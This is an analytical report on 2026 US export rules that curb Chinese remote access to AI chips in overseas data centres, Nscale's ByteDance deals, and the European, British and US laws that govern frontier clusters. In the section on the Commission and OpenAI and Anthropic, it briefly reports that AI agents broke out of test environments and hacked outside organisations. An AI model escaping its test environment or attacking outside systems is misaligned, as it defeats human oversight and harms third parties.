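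The rule also covers access supplied through a middleman. If Millbrook rents 500 chips to a Singaporean reseller and knows that the reseller will pass them on to ByteDance, the rule applies as if ByteDance had signed the contract.

A licence can also become necessary long after the chips arrive. If a British bank gives up its 500 chips at Millbrook in 2027 and a Chinese games company wants to take them over, the owner or operator must first get a licence. Although the chips stay in place, BIS treats the change in their use as a transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, this requirement applies even to a company that had no part in the original purchase.

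Under the *de minimis* rule, the EAR normally do not apply to a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has removed that exception here, so a covered chip stays covered inside a server built in Europe or Asia.

### How many chips are 12 million TPP?

BIS set the threshold for a "significant" volume at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Nvidia's rating for the B200, excluding the "sparse" figures that BIS ignores, is 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the chip's TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. A provider can therefore supply up to 333 of these chips without passing the threshold (12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3).

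| Chip | TPP per chip | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 201 |

These are small clusters by current standards. At the Millbrook figure of 2 kilowatts a chip, 334 B200s need about two thirds of a megawatt, or 0.3% of the power planned for the first stage at Narvik. Three full racks of GB300s, with 72 chips each, are enough to pass the threshold.

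BIS wanted to catch clusters that could train or run advanced models, and whether 12 million TPP is the right level for that depends on which of the two it cares about more. On 16-bit numbers a B200 performs 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 333 of them ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), they would perform:

333 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

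That is about seven times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, but a tiny fraction of what training a frontier model takes today. The threshold is therefore far below what frontier training needs, but 333 chips can still serve a capable finished model to many people.

TPP measures speed, so it does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company would exceed the threshold by renting 400 B200s for a week, but not by renting 300 for five years.

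BIS also adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network so that they work as one. If the neocloud at Millbrook gives a Chinese customer 200 B200s there and another 200 at a second site, each site supplies 7.2 million TPP. Neither site would need a licence on its own, but if they are linked, the total is 14.4 million TPP and both need one.

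It is less clear whether unrelated Chinese customers should be counted separately or together. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each, but Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of "companies". A careful provider would combine their computing power until BIS clarifies the point.

### One Chinese customer can affect the other tenants

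If Chinese companies share a site with a frontier lab, the rule could also require a licence for the lab's chips. The requirement covers chips destined for a data centre that serves a Chinese customer above the threshold, and it is not obviously limited to the chips that customer will use.

Suppose Millbrook rents 500 B200s to a Chinese games company and the rest of the hall to a hyperscaler, which then orders 10,000 more. Read literally, § 744.24 requires a licence for those 10,000 chips too, because they would go into a data centre that supplies a Chinese company with 18 million TPP. BIS may not have intended this, and the comment period is a good opportunity to ask. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

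Nscale already has the two customers at separate sites in Norway, with ByteDance's chips at Glomfjord and Microsoft due to use Narvik. But if Nscale ran the two as linked data centres, deliveries for Microsoft could depend on a licence for ByteDance. A frontier lab negotiating a lease now has good reason to ask who else uses the site and any site connected to it, and could reasonably demand that the provider promise to keep large Chinese customers out.

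### The February deadline

Providers that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, which is by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". As the rule is worded, applying by that date is not enough. US agencies normally have up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, so a provider that applied in December could miss the deadline while waiting for a decision.

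BIS will review each application case by case and has announced no presumption for or against approval. Its policy on chip exports to China gives some indication of what it may require. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse to license certain chips for China itself. Buyers of those chips must screen their own customers to prevent remote access by unauthorised users, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). BIS could easily put the same condition on a provider in Norway.

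The threat of "future export restrictions" is vague but serious for a growing neocloud. Most of Nscale's contracted chips are not yet in service, so if BIS restricted deliveries to the whole company, Nscale could not fulfil its contracts with Microsoft or Anthropic. Those contracts are worth more to Nscale than any Chinese customer.

### Five countries with a separate requirement

The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depends on the destination, so it applies even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

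*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt from the destination requirement if they file monthly reports. Fluidstack should therefore be able to receive chips in Indonesia without a licence now that it has moved its headquarters to America. Nscale, which has its head office in London, needs a licence even though Britain is in Country Group A:5.

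The exclusion for American companies does not apply to § 744.24. An American provider could bring 6,000 chips into Indonesia for an American customer after arranging the reports, but it would need a licence to supply them to a Chinese customer.

### Nscale's Chinese customers

In April 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025) reported that Nscale, then less than a year old, was trying to raise about $2.7 billion on the strength of a pending partnership with ByteDance. Nscale planned to fill data centres around the world with Nvidia chips, and companies such as ByteDance would rent the chips to train and run AI models. Goldman Sachs was to lead the $1.8 billion of debt, and the other $900 million would come from preferred and convertible shares, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nscale looks to raise $2.7bn for AI infrastructure*.

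The deal that followed was much smaller. In June 2025 Nscale signed a $105 million loan, with Macquarie Bank as agent for the lenders, to finance 2,304 B200 chips at Glomfjord for its customer Spring. The chips total 82.9 million TPP (2,304 × 36,000), or 6.9 times the new threshold. At 2 kilowatts each, they would draw about 4.6 megawatts, most of the 6.4 megawatts Glomfjord was reportedly running at this autumn.

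Nscale's S-1 of 18 September 2026 did not name its largest customer, but an exhibit to its draft registration statement helped identify it. According to *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026), the exhibit contained the loan agreement, which referred to a cloud services contract between Spring and an Nscale company. ByteDance appeared in neither document. The Financial Times linked Spring to ByteDance on 23 September and reported that Spring had provided nearly three quarters of Nscale's sales in 2025.

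Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, put the share at 73%. That is about $24 million of the year's $33 million. Some reports have wrongly named Microsoft as the customer behind the 73%.

Nscale's largest customer, which it again did not name, still accounted for 52% of revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $73 million. The customer was probably ByteDance again. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nscale expects the share to drop below 20% this year as its contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic grow, an explanation that would make little sense if the customer were Microsoft.

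The 20% forecast looks optimistic. If the customer kept paying $73 million every six months, Nscale would need more than $730 million in revenue for the year to meet the forecast, and it had earned $307.5 million after nine months.

If all $73 million came from the chips at Glomfjord, ByteDance would have paid about $7.30 per chip for every hour of the half-year, which seems high for a bulk contract. More likely, ByteDance was also paying for chips elsewhere, and later reports mention capacity in Iceland. In February 2026, Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion loan for clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and Britain, but did not say which tenants would use them.

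By 1 December, Nscale had agreements worth about $3 billion with Chinese technology companies, at various stages of completion, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). This short report from a minor outlet warrants some caution, particularly on Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind WeChat.

| Customer | Location | Chips | Multiple of the threshold | Position in early December 2026 |
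|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, through Spring | Glomfjord, Norway | 2,304 B200s | 6.9 | In service; licence needed by about 17 February |
| ByteDance | Iceland | Not public | Not public | Leased; licence reportedly needed |
| Tencent | Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s | 30 | Planned |
| Alibaba | Not public | Not public | Not public | Earlier talks; no final deal reported |

The Tencent plan is the most difficult case because the chips are going to one of the five listed countries, Nscale is not American, and the customer has its headquarters in China. Nscale would have to satisfy BIS on both the destination and the customer. The 90-day allowance won't help because the service had not started when the rule came out.

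The Chinese agreements are worth about $3 billion, equivalent to roughly 3% of Nscale's total contract value in November. Nscale would survive losing them, but they could provide revenue while much larger sites are still under construction. The company is also trying to sell shares. Faisal reports that it has considered delaying its listing until 2027, and that some investors think $16 billion to $19 billion is a more reasonable valuation than the $30 billion it wants.

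Nscale's lenders have a more direct interest in the licence. A lender that finances equipment for one customer can usually demand early repayment if the customer's contract ends or becomes illegal to perform. If the Macquarie loan allows this and BIS refuses a licence, Nscale could have to repay whatever remains of the $105 million at once. It could rent the chips to another customer, but probably not immediately.

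The Financial Times identified Glomfjord's equipment suppliers as Aivres and Kaytus, according to Faisal. Both are subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese technology group on the Entity List, although neither is on the list itself. Nscale disclosed in November that it was reviewing its ties to a blacklisted company, which it did not name.

### Could ByteDance's recommendations be exempt?

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. These systems predict what a user will want to see or buy next. TikTok's feed is one of them, so the exemption seems at first to cover ByteDance.

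The exemption covers a particular use, though, and ByteDance also develops chatbots and models that generate video and sound. The 2025 offering document described customers such as ByteDance renting Nscale's chips to train and operate AI models. That doesn't settle whether ByteDance's use is exempt, because a recommender is also an AI model, but it hardly suggests a cluster reserved for recommending videos.

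A mixed cluster would raise a counting problem. If ByteDance used 2,000 of the 2,304 chips for recommendations and 304 to develop a chatbot, the chatbot chips would total 10.9 million TPP, just below the threshold. Moving another 100 chips to the chatbot would raise the total to 14.5 million, over the threshold. ByteDance could do this from Beijing in an afternoon, with no visible change to the racks in Norway. It is also unclear whether BIS would let a provider leave the exempt chips out of the count.

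Nscale may know more than most providers about how a customer uses its chips. Faisal reports that the Macquarie loan required Nscale to monitor Spring's use of the chips and report any suspicious configurations. Such monitoring might show that thousands of chips were working together on one long job, which is typical of training a large model. It would not necessarily show what the model was for, since companies also train large recommendation models.

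Bloomberg reported on 19 November that Nscale would have to apply for a licence to continue serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland, according to Faisal. It would not need a licence if the exemption plainly covered the whole service. ByteDance could still argue that part of its use is exempt, but for a provider that depends on further deliveries from Nvidia, applying for a licence is safer than relying on a customer's description of its own work.

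### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". If a Chinese company may not receive a chip in Norway without a licence, it makes little sense to let it use the same chip remotely from Beijing. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the control aims to stop companies from getting around restrictions on physical shipments. The rule lists the uses that worry the US government, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

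Few of the rule's critics dispute that Chinese companies can get around a ban on buying chips by renting them. The legal argument is about past rentals. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that were already giving Chinese companies remote access. If BIS is right, some providers may have broken the law before November 2026.

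Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send chips to a third country for a company headquartered in China, so a provider's obligations probably depend largely on what "for" means. On a narrow reading, a chip is for the company that takes delivery of it. BIS's example of a Chinese cloud provider abroad fits that reading, as does the long-standing view that cloud services fell outside the EAR. On a wide reading, chips that a neocloud buys to fill an order from one Chinese customer are for that customer, whoever owns them.

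The wide reading doesn't quite contradict the 2009 opinion, because BIS could hold that the rental needed no licence but the shipment that made it possible did. Still, a provider that had read the opinion in good faith would have been surprised by that requirement.

The difference matters at Glomfjord. The loan paid for a specific number of chips, and the loan agreement referred to Spring's contract, so it would be hard to argue that Nscale bought them for the general market. Shipping them to Norway might therefore have required a licence on the wide reading, but not on the narrow one. The Financial Times reported that the arrangement was legal. The narrow reading seems stronger, because BIS left its cloud opinions in place for years while Chinese companies rented chips abroad, and it needed a new regulation to stop them.

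BIS's May 2026 guidance allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using chips they already had, so long as they otherwise complied with the EAR. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) points out that this reprieve was only temporary. BIS also directed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which the firm thinks may be a sign of stricter enforcement.

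To get a licence by February, a provider must tell BIS whom it has been serving and with how many chips. A provider that fears the wide reading may therefore prefer to end the service quietly and not apply. BIS would then learn less about past rentals than it would have under a clear amnesty.

### Doubts about enforcement

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan's report in The Next Web quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The text is unclear, so BIS officials will have to decide what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender, and they may not know what the drafters intended. In July, the head of BIS had already described its enforcement staff as too small.

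A customer could also stay within the rule by splitting its order among providers. ByteDance could rent 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated providers and have 3,000 chips, with each data centre supplying only 10.8 million TPP. No provider would need a licence or have to know about the others. The chips would be too scattered to train one large model efficiently, but they could serve finished models quite well.

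Concealing the customer would be illegal but not very difficult. Spring's link to ByteDance became widely known because Nscale had to file its loan agreement when it sought an American listing. Most neoclouds are private companies that never publish such documents. BIS relies on neoclouds to trace who owns their customers, and it has few ways to check their work from Washington.

BIS's warning to countries that tolerate evasion also applies to Norway and Iceland, which could face penalties including import restrictions and a downgrade. A private company's choice of customer could therefore strain either country's relations with the United States.

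Some also argue that a complete ban would be a mistake. A provider can switch off a rented cluster but can't recover a chip smuggled into China. If Chinese companies couldn't rent chips, they would have more reason to smuggle them or buy Chinese ones. Case-by-case licensing avoids a complete ban, since BIS could approve a closely monitored rental and refuse one it could not monitor.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He called it an important step and said the most advanced American chips were not for sale to China. He did not mention that a provider can still rent them to Chinese companies below the threshold, or above it with a licence.

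The rule may work best against large, visible deals, where the provider needs more Nvidia chips and has other customers to protect. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese lab, cancelled a $150 million rental of Nvidia chips in Indonesia after the rule came out, according to Faisal.

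## Which country's law applies to a frontier cluster in Britain, Norway or the EU?

Several countries' laws apply to the same cluster, but to different companies. The host country regulates whoever runs the data centre. The European Union regulates the company that sells an AI model on its market, wherever its computers are. The United States can order an American lab or hyperscaler to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored on a rented disk in Norway. US export rules also apply to the chips wherever they go.

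| Law | Who has to comply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's Data Centre Regulation | Data-centre operators | In force since January 2025, with more duties since July 2026 |
| Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Data-centre operators, among others | Through the Commons in June 2026; still a bill in September |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Data-centre and cloud providers, mostly medium-sized or larger | In force through national laws |
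| EU's Data Act | Cloud providers, among others | In application since September 2025 |
| EU's Cloud and AI Development Act | Mainly public bodies that buy cloud services | Proposal of June 2026 |
| EU's AI Act | Companies that provide models and AI systems | Commission can enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026; not yet law in Norway |
| US CLOUD Act | Communication and cloud companies under US jurisdiction | In force since March 2018 |

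### Norway

Since 1 January 2025, anyone who sells data-centre services in Norway has had to register with Nkom, the communications regulator. The duty also covers companies that run a data centre for themselves if it has more than 0.5 megawatts of grid capacity, according to Nkom slides published by Datacenter Forum. Existing operators had until 1 July 2025 to register. Registration is not a permit, and Nkom's security director, Svein Scheie, told Datacenter Forum that operators can start work as soon as they have registered.

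The operator then has to protect the building and its own systems. The Norwegian government's 2024 data centre regulation, *Datasenterforskrift*, requires physical barriers, ways of detecting and responding to intruders, and written procedures for access rights, logging and backups. Operators must also tell the authorities and customers about security incidents, and make sure their contractors comply with the rules. Nkom can issue orders and carry out security audits, according to Schjødt's *Navigating data center regulation in Norway*. DatacenterDynamics reports that fines can reach 5% of annual turnover. If Nkom counted the whole company's turnover, Nscale could be fined more than $15 million based on its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

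Since 1 July 2026, Norway has also required operators to keep an up-to-date record of their customers' names, contact details and the location of their equipment, according to CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026). Nkom, the National Security Authority, the domestic security service, the police and prosecutors can demand this information under certain conditions, mostly related to national security or crime. Operators also need a representative in Norway with the authority to answer them.

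The record probably lists only the operator's direct customers. Nscale's customer at Narvik is Microsoft. If OpenAI used the cluster through Azure, Nscale could give the Norwegian security service an accurate customer list without OpenAI on it.

Nkom is also new to this work. Its first round of inspections, in autumn 2025, covered 17 operators and was based on their own security assessments (Nkom's *Tilsynsrapport kartleggingstilsyn datasenter 2025*). In its 2026 risk report, Nkom calls better data-centre security particularly important (Telecompaper's *Nkom annual risk and vulnerability report highlights data centre sector*).

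Norway's control over grid capacity may matter more to a frontier lab than the country's security rules. Since July the government has been able to move a customer to the front of the grid queue for national security reasons, and other customers can lose capacity that they have reserved but not yet used. CMS notes that this can happen even if they have already invested in a site. The state wouldn't normally owe them compensation. Narvik is unfinished, so the government could in principle reassign much of the power planned for it, although the ministry intends the rule as a narrow exception.

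In September the energy regulator, NVE, warned Nscale of a coercive fine, a penalty meant to force compliance, because the company had started building at Narvik without submitting a required analysis of how the site's surplus heat could be used, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026).

On 9 November 2026 the Norwegian government announced that it aims to introduce licences for data centres, so that their growth is controlled and benefits society (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*, 2026). The plan pleased critics of the data-centre boom and may help the minority government pass its budget, according to *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (Norway's News in English, 2026). A licensing authority could ask what a cluster is for before it opens,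 which Nkom's register doesn't require. It isn't clear whether sites already under construction would need a licence.

### Britain

The British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside power stations and water supplies. This gives operators closer contact with the security agencies and more help in an emergency, but imposes no new legal duties.

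The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would make data centres an essential service under Britain's existing cyber security regulations. As introduced, the bill covers commercial data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment and companies' private ones with at least 10 megawatts. Operators would have to manage security risks, notify their regulator of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a report within 72 hours. They would also have to alert affected customers (Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*).

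The Commons finished with the UK cyber bill on 16 June 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords the next day, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). On 10 September the law firm Gowling WLG still described it as a bill. It won't change much on the day it becomes law, because ministers must first write codes of practice and bring the duties into force through further regulations, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*.

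The bill is meant to keep services running. In arguing for it, the UK government cites an outage that disrupted patient care at a hospital trust and the 62% of large businesses that rely on data centres. It does not discuss which models a lab trains in a data centre as part of that argument.

Nscale's planned site at Loughton would be far above the threshold, but the data-centre part of the bill would not cover any Nscale site until one is running in Britain. The company may already have duties under the 2018 regulations as a cloud provider with its head office in Britain. The Information Commissioner's Office supervises such providers and usually acts only after something has gone wrong.

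### The European Union

NIS2, the EU's main cyber security directive, covers both data-centre and cloud providers. They must manage risks to their systems and suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. For the most important companies, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation* calls the British bill a much more limited overhaul.

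At Sines, in Portugal, this could put two regulators in charge of one hall. Portugal supervises Start Campus, which owns the building, as a data-centre provider. If Nscale counts as a cloud provider, its regulator is in the country where it has its main EU establishment, which need not be Portugal.

Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of EU law through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement. It had not adopted the NIS2 directive this way by January 2025, according to Chambers. Norway's Digital Security Act follows an older version of the directive and applies to cloud services as well as sectors such as energy and health (Simonsen Vogt Wiig's *The Digital Security Act and the Digital Security Regulations*).

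The EU's Data Act deals more directly with foreign governments' access to data. Since 12 September 2025, it has required cloud providers to take reasonable technical, legal and contractual steps to stop foreign authorities from getting non-personal data held in the EU when handing it over would break European law. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could count as such data.

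Suppose an American court orders Microsoft to hand over a Portuguese manufacturer's design files from Sines. A treaty between the United States and the EU or Portugal could make the order enforceable under the Data Act. Without one, Microsoft may comply only if the American legal system requires the order to be specific, reasoned and proportionate, lets a court review Microsoft's objection, and allows that court to consider interests protected by European law. American warrants may well meet these conditions, in which case Microsoft must hand over as little as possible. If a warrant didn't meet them, Microsoft would have to break either American or EU law, because the Data Act doesn't cancel an American order.

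These limits apply to data held in the EU, so they cover Sines but would cover Narvik only through the EEA Agreement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does apply in Norway, separately protects personal data.

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would go further by giving public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service has enough protection from foreign control (WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud*, 2026). In some tenders, buyers could also give points for "European added value". These would make up 15 of 120 points, so a clearly better foreign bid could still win (Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*).

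The proposal also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and to meet the EU's needs by 2035, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The EU therefore has a reason to welcome foreign tenants even as it discourages its own ministries from depending on them. Microsoft could still rent chips at Sines and sell AI services from there to private companies, but a Portuguese ministry might have to assess Microsoft's exposure to American law before buying those services. Nscale is British, so it would also count as foreign unless the final law makes an exception.

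### The AI Act regulates the company behind the model

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, apply to the *provider*, meaning the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of its models whether they run in Texas, Portugal or Abu Dhabi. Hosting a cluster does not in itself bring a company under the Act. Nscale would become a provider only if it offered a model of its own.

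Providers of the most capable models have extra duties to test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. About 1,400 Nvidia B200s would reach that total in 90 days at 40% of their rated speed on 16-bit numbers. The Act does not require a neocloud that rents out this much capacity to find out whether the tenant has trained such a model.

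One duty does affect the host indirectly. The provider must protect the physical infrastructure the model runs on, as well as the software. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission's first questions under the Act covered safeguards of this kind. A lab that rents its computers can't describe the locks and cameras without the host's help, so it needs a contract that gives it the right to inspect the site and see the entry records.

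Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents, and if they aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access to the model, and the Commission can tell the provider not to log what the evaluators do. This comes from a Norwegian ministry's summary of the EU procedure, published in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026).

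In an urgent case the Commission can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission exercises these powers through documents, model access and the market, so it doesn't need to send anyone to the data centre. However, it may not have enough staff to use them often. Pisonero Hernández reported before August, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, that fewer than a third of the office's staff worked on AI safety.

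### The Commission's steps towards OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it sent questions about safety, security and model training to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

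Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, neither company was publicly under formal investigation.

Some lawyers think the Commission has no case, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. That argument seems stronger if the models were already on sale, or if the tests were part of the risk assessment that the Act requires. But if the lawyers are right, a lab could do its riskiest work on a rented cluster in Europe with little supervision under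 the Act until it released the model.

### Does the AI Act apply in Norway?

The Act doesn't apply as Norwegian law. According to Europalov, the responsible ministry recorded on 12 November 2026 that the Act was still not part of the EEA Agreement and that nobody had set a date for its introduction. Norway's parliament must also consent before the Act can bind the country, according to an earlier ministry note on Europalov.

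Norway's government originally wanted its own AI law in force by late summer 2026. In August it hoped to put a bill to parliament in spring 2027, according to Estep (2026), in *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*. On 30 October it opened a consultation on the EU's latest changes to the AI Act, but the consultation does not alter any existing Norwegian rule (Teige (2026), in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*).

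This gap makes less difference at Narvik than it might seem. If OpenAI served a model from Narvik to users in Germany, it would have to comply with the Act because it offers the model in the EU. A separate service from Narvik only for Norwegians would fall outside the Act, but OpenAI would still have to meet EU standards to sell the same model in Germany. Only a model that nobody offers in the EU would escape the Act's rules for models, and a frontier lab is unlikely to give up that market for the sake of a Norwegian data centre.

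### The CLOUD Act

In 2013 an American judge issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress settled the matter by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act.

Under the Act, a communication or cloud company within US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored and whoever owns the disk or the building. At Narvik and Sines, Nscale provides the machines, but Microsoft runs its own cloud on them. If Microsoft can retrieve a customer's files from its US headquarters, it almost certainly controls them, and Nscale may never learn of a warrant.

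OpenAI would be in much the same position as a tenant. American investigators could ask it for a user's chats, or ask Microsoft if OpenAI used Azure. Since 2017 the US Justice Department has advised prosecutors to approach a business customer before its cloud provider where they can. Because OpenAI's model weights are its own property rather than a customer's messages, an ordinary subpoena to OpenAI could cover them without relying on the CLOUD Act.

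A European company can also fall under US jurisdiction if it does enough business in the United States. Nscale has American sites and plans to list in New York, so it would struggle to argue that US courts have no power over it. But US jurisdiction over Nscale doesn't mean that Nscale controls its tenants' data.

To get the contents of someone's messages, US investigators normally need a judge to find probable cause that the messages contain evidence of a crime. The CLOUD Act doesn't give the US government a standing right to search European data centres, though intelligence agencies have separate powers. A company that receives an order can object if the customer is not American and compliance would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington. Britain's agreement, in force since October 2022, also lets British authorities send certain orders directly to American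 companies. No such agreement with Norway or the EU appears to be in force, so an American court would weigh their laws under more general principles.

The US government can also interrupt a service. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, responded that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". For a European hospital that relies on a model, losing the service may be more dangerous than a warrant for its files, and using a local data centre would not help with either problem.

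### Encryption keys, European staff and contract terms

American cloud companies offer their European customers several kinds of protection from orders like these. One is to let customers keep their own encryption keys. If a Norwegian bank stores encrypted files on Microsoft's cloud and only the bank has the key, Microsoft can hand over only unreadable data. The CLOUD Act doesn't require a company to decrypt data when it can't.

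Encryption works well for storage but badly for AI, because the data must be decrypted while the model runs. Newer Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor, which makes it harder for the host to spy on the tenant. But a tenant such as OpenAI can usually read the chats it stores, and a US warrant can be addressed to it. Encryption therefore protects an American lab's data from its British host, but it protects the lab's European users from the US government only if the lab can't read what it has stored.

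Microsoft also promises that, in its sovereign cloud service, staff living in Europe will approve and monitor any remote access by its engineers elsewhere. This reduces the risk of abuse and might slow an improper order. However, the European staff work for a group with an American parent, which a US court can punish if the staff refuse to help.

A separate operator offers better protection against American court orders. Bleu in France, owned by Orange and Capgemini, and Delos in Germany, owned by SAP, were set up to run Microsoft's software in data centres that Microsoft doesn't control. An American court would find it much harder to order Microsoft to produce their customers' data, though both companies still depend on Microsoft for updates. Nscale's arrangement at Narvik is nearly the reverse, because a European company supplies the hardware and Microsoft controls the cloud.

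Contract terms are the weakest of these protections, but they have some value. Microsoft has promised since 2020 to challenge government requests for business customers' data whenever it has a legal basis, and in 2025 it promised to fight any order to suspend its European cloud services. A well-funded company can get an order narrowed or withdrawn in court, but its contracts can't override a statute. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval. He answered under oath that he could not, but said that such a transfer had never happened.

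### Three orders for one Norwegian cluster

Suppose an American lab rents a cluster in Norway directly from a British neocloud. The neocloud owns the building and machines, and also has data centres in the United States. The lab sells its model in the EU and stores users' chats on the Norwegian cluster, encrypted with its own keys.

| Order | Who receives it | Who can comply | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
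| US warrant for one user's chats | The lab | The lab | Nobody outright; the lab can ask the court to cancel or narrow it |
| Inspection by Nkom | The neocloud | The neocloud, for the site and its own records | The lab, if inspectors ask for its model or chats under the operator's duties |
| Commission's request about the model's security | The lab | The lab, with records from the neocloud | The neocloud, unless its contract obliges it to help |

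The warrant is for the chats of a user in Germany whom the FBI suspects of fraud. An engineer in San Francisco can copy them from Norway the same afternoon, without any Norwegian court reviewing the request. The lab could object that the GDPR restricts handing personal data to foreign authorities. If the American judge rejected that argument, the lab would have to choose between contempt of court in America and a possible European fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The FBI could also seek the data from the neocloud, which does business in America too, but it would get only encrypted disks.

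Nkom's inspectors deal with the neocloud's representative in Norway. They can check the fences, the entry system and the emergency plans, and ask which customer has equipment in which hall. The neocloud can appeal against an order, but it can't use the confidentiality of its contract with the lab as a reason to turn the inspectors away. If the lab leased the whole building and ran it itself, the lab could become the operator and deal with the inspectors instead.

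If the Commission asks a lab who could physically reach the machines that hold its model's weights, the lab needs the neocloud's entry records to answer. The Commission can't fine the neocloud under the AI Act for withholding them, because the neocloud isn't the model's provider. It would probably blame the lab for choosing a neocloud without securing a right to the records. Hosting the model in Norway, where the AI Act isn't in force, wouldn't exempt the lab from the request, because the lab sells the model in the EU. If the machines held only an unreleased model, the research exemption would be a better defence.

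British authorities also have legal power over the neocloud. A court in London can order a British company to produce documents it controls, which may include records held in Norway.

### Does the capacity deserve the word "sovereign"?

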